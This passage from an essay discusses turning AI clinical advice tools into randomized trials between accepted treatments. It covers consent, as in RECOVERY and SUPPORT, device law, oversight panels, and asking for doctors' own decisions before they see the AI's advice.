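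Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024), in *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions*, show that with some common algorithms for adaptive randomization, repeating a trial could produce a positive estimate one time and a negative one the next, however many people took part. Their work concerns health apps that learn from all their users together, but a shared clinical adviser could learn in the same way. Fixed, equal randomization probabilities would be safer for a first trial.

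### Who would have to agree?

If a company randomized its advice without telling anyone, doctors and patients would mistake a random choice for a judgement about the evidence. An honest company would explain that both treatments are accepted, that nobody knows which is better, and that the patient can join a trial in which a computer chooses. If the patient and her doctor agree, the trial comes close to randomizing the treatment itself. They may also be more likely to follow the computer's choice than an ordinary recommendation, which would reduce the dilution.

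Consent can be quick. RECOVERY used a three-page leaflet, and a doctor independent of the study team could act as the legal representative for a patient too ill to decide. In TASTE, patients agreed verbally before the emergency procedure, and the investigators asked them to confirm in writing within 24 hours.

Patients still need to know the risks, because two accepted treatments can have very different results. An American trial called SUPPORT assigned 1,316 extremely premature babies to a lower or higher range of blood oxygen, both within the limits doctors commonly used. In 2010 the investigators reported that 19.9% of babies in the lower range died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% in the higher range. However, severe eye disease was less common among survivors in the lower range. In 2013 federal officials criticized the consent forms for not explaining such risks properly.

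The law limits how far researchers can simplify consent. American ethics committees can waive it only if a study poses no more than minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver, among other conditions. European Union rules allow simpler consent for certain low-risk trials that assign whole groups of patients to medicines already on the market. A committee might accept simplified consent for a trial comparing two similar blood pressure drugs but refuse it for one comparing two operations. Zhao warns that the rapid randomization used in health apps would be unethical for high-risk treatments.

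Randomized advice might also change the software's legal status. The American exemption from medical device rules requires that doctors be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and a random choice has no medical basis to review. A company would probably have to present the choice as part of an approved trial.

Doctors would keep their duty to the individual patient. *Tocilizumab in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* explains that patients could not join the trial if their attending doctor thought taking part would put them at substantial risk. A doctor who thinks one treatment is wrong for a patient should say so before the computer assigns one. The remaining patients still form two comparable groups, though the result won't apply to those whom doctors excluded. Patients should also be able to refuse, especially when the choice depends on how they weigh benefits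 against side effects.

Somebody also has to decide whether clinical equipoise exists. The AI company is a poor choice, because it may have commercial ties to a drug maker, and its tool is likely to report the current consensus. A panel of clinicians, patients and methodologists could instead review the evidence and propose a comparison to an ethics committee. A separate committee would need to monitor the results, as one did in RECOVERY, and stop the trial if one treatment proved clearly worse.

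The panel would have to weigh the risk of running a trial against the risk of not running one. In the example of 100,000 patients, suppose the usual treatment causes 2 more deaths per 100 patients than the alternative. Giving everyone the usual treatment would then cause 2,000 extra deaths a year until somebody discovered the difference. If the alternative is instead worse by the same amount, giving it to 5,000 patients in a trial would cause 100 extra deaths. This comparison supports running trials when the evidence is weak, but it can't justify enrolling patients without their consent.

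Randomizing between accepted treatments would not help test a treatment that everyone considers essential, because leaving it out would not be accepted care. A panel could still propose a trial, but it would face the reluctance that slowed earlier trials of standard practices. The panel might start with a less contentious question, such as whether patients who have done well on a drug for a year can stop taking it.

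### Several tools, or the doctor's decision first

Hospitals could deliberately use several independent AI tools. This would preserve variation wherever the tools gave different advice, but the variation would be informative only if the choice of tool were unrelated to patients' prognosis. If teaching hospitals chose one product and small rural hospitals another, researchers comparing the products would also be comparing the hospitals. A health system could make the comparison much more useful by randomly assigning the products to similar hospitals.

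Another option is to ask for the doctor's decision before showing the AI's advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and her colleagues tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestions about food, including asking for their own answer first. These designs reduced overreliance, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most. Busy doctors might dislike the extra step too.

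A record of doctors' first decisions would preserve their disagreement even if they all then followed the AI. Researchers could see which treatments doctors doubted and how often the AI changed their minds. But if a doctor switched to the AI's choice, the record would not show how the patient would have done on the treatment the doctor first chose. If the doctor kept to that treatment, the patient would receive it, but the doctor might have kept to it for reasons related to the patient's health.

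A health system could combine this step with randomization. When the doctor's first choice differed from the AI's recommendation, and a panel had already judged both acceptable, the computer could offer to choose between them at random, with the patient's consent. Suppose that doctors and the AI differ on 20% of the 100,000 patients, and half of those patients agree to take part. The health system would then have the 10,000 patients it needs for the trial in the example, all with a disputed best treatment. If the AI always recommends drug A, each patient would get either drug A or the drug her own doctor preferred.

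Withholding the AI from a random group of doctors would preserve their old habits and provide a baseline for measuring convergence. But those habits would be no more informative than they were before. The same would be true of any differences between doctors that remained because certainty ratings made them less willing to follow the AI.
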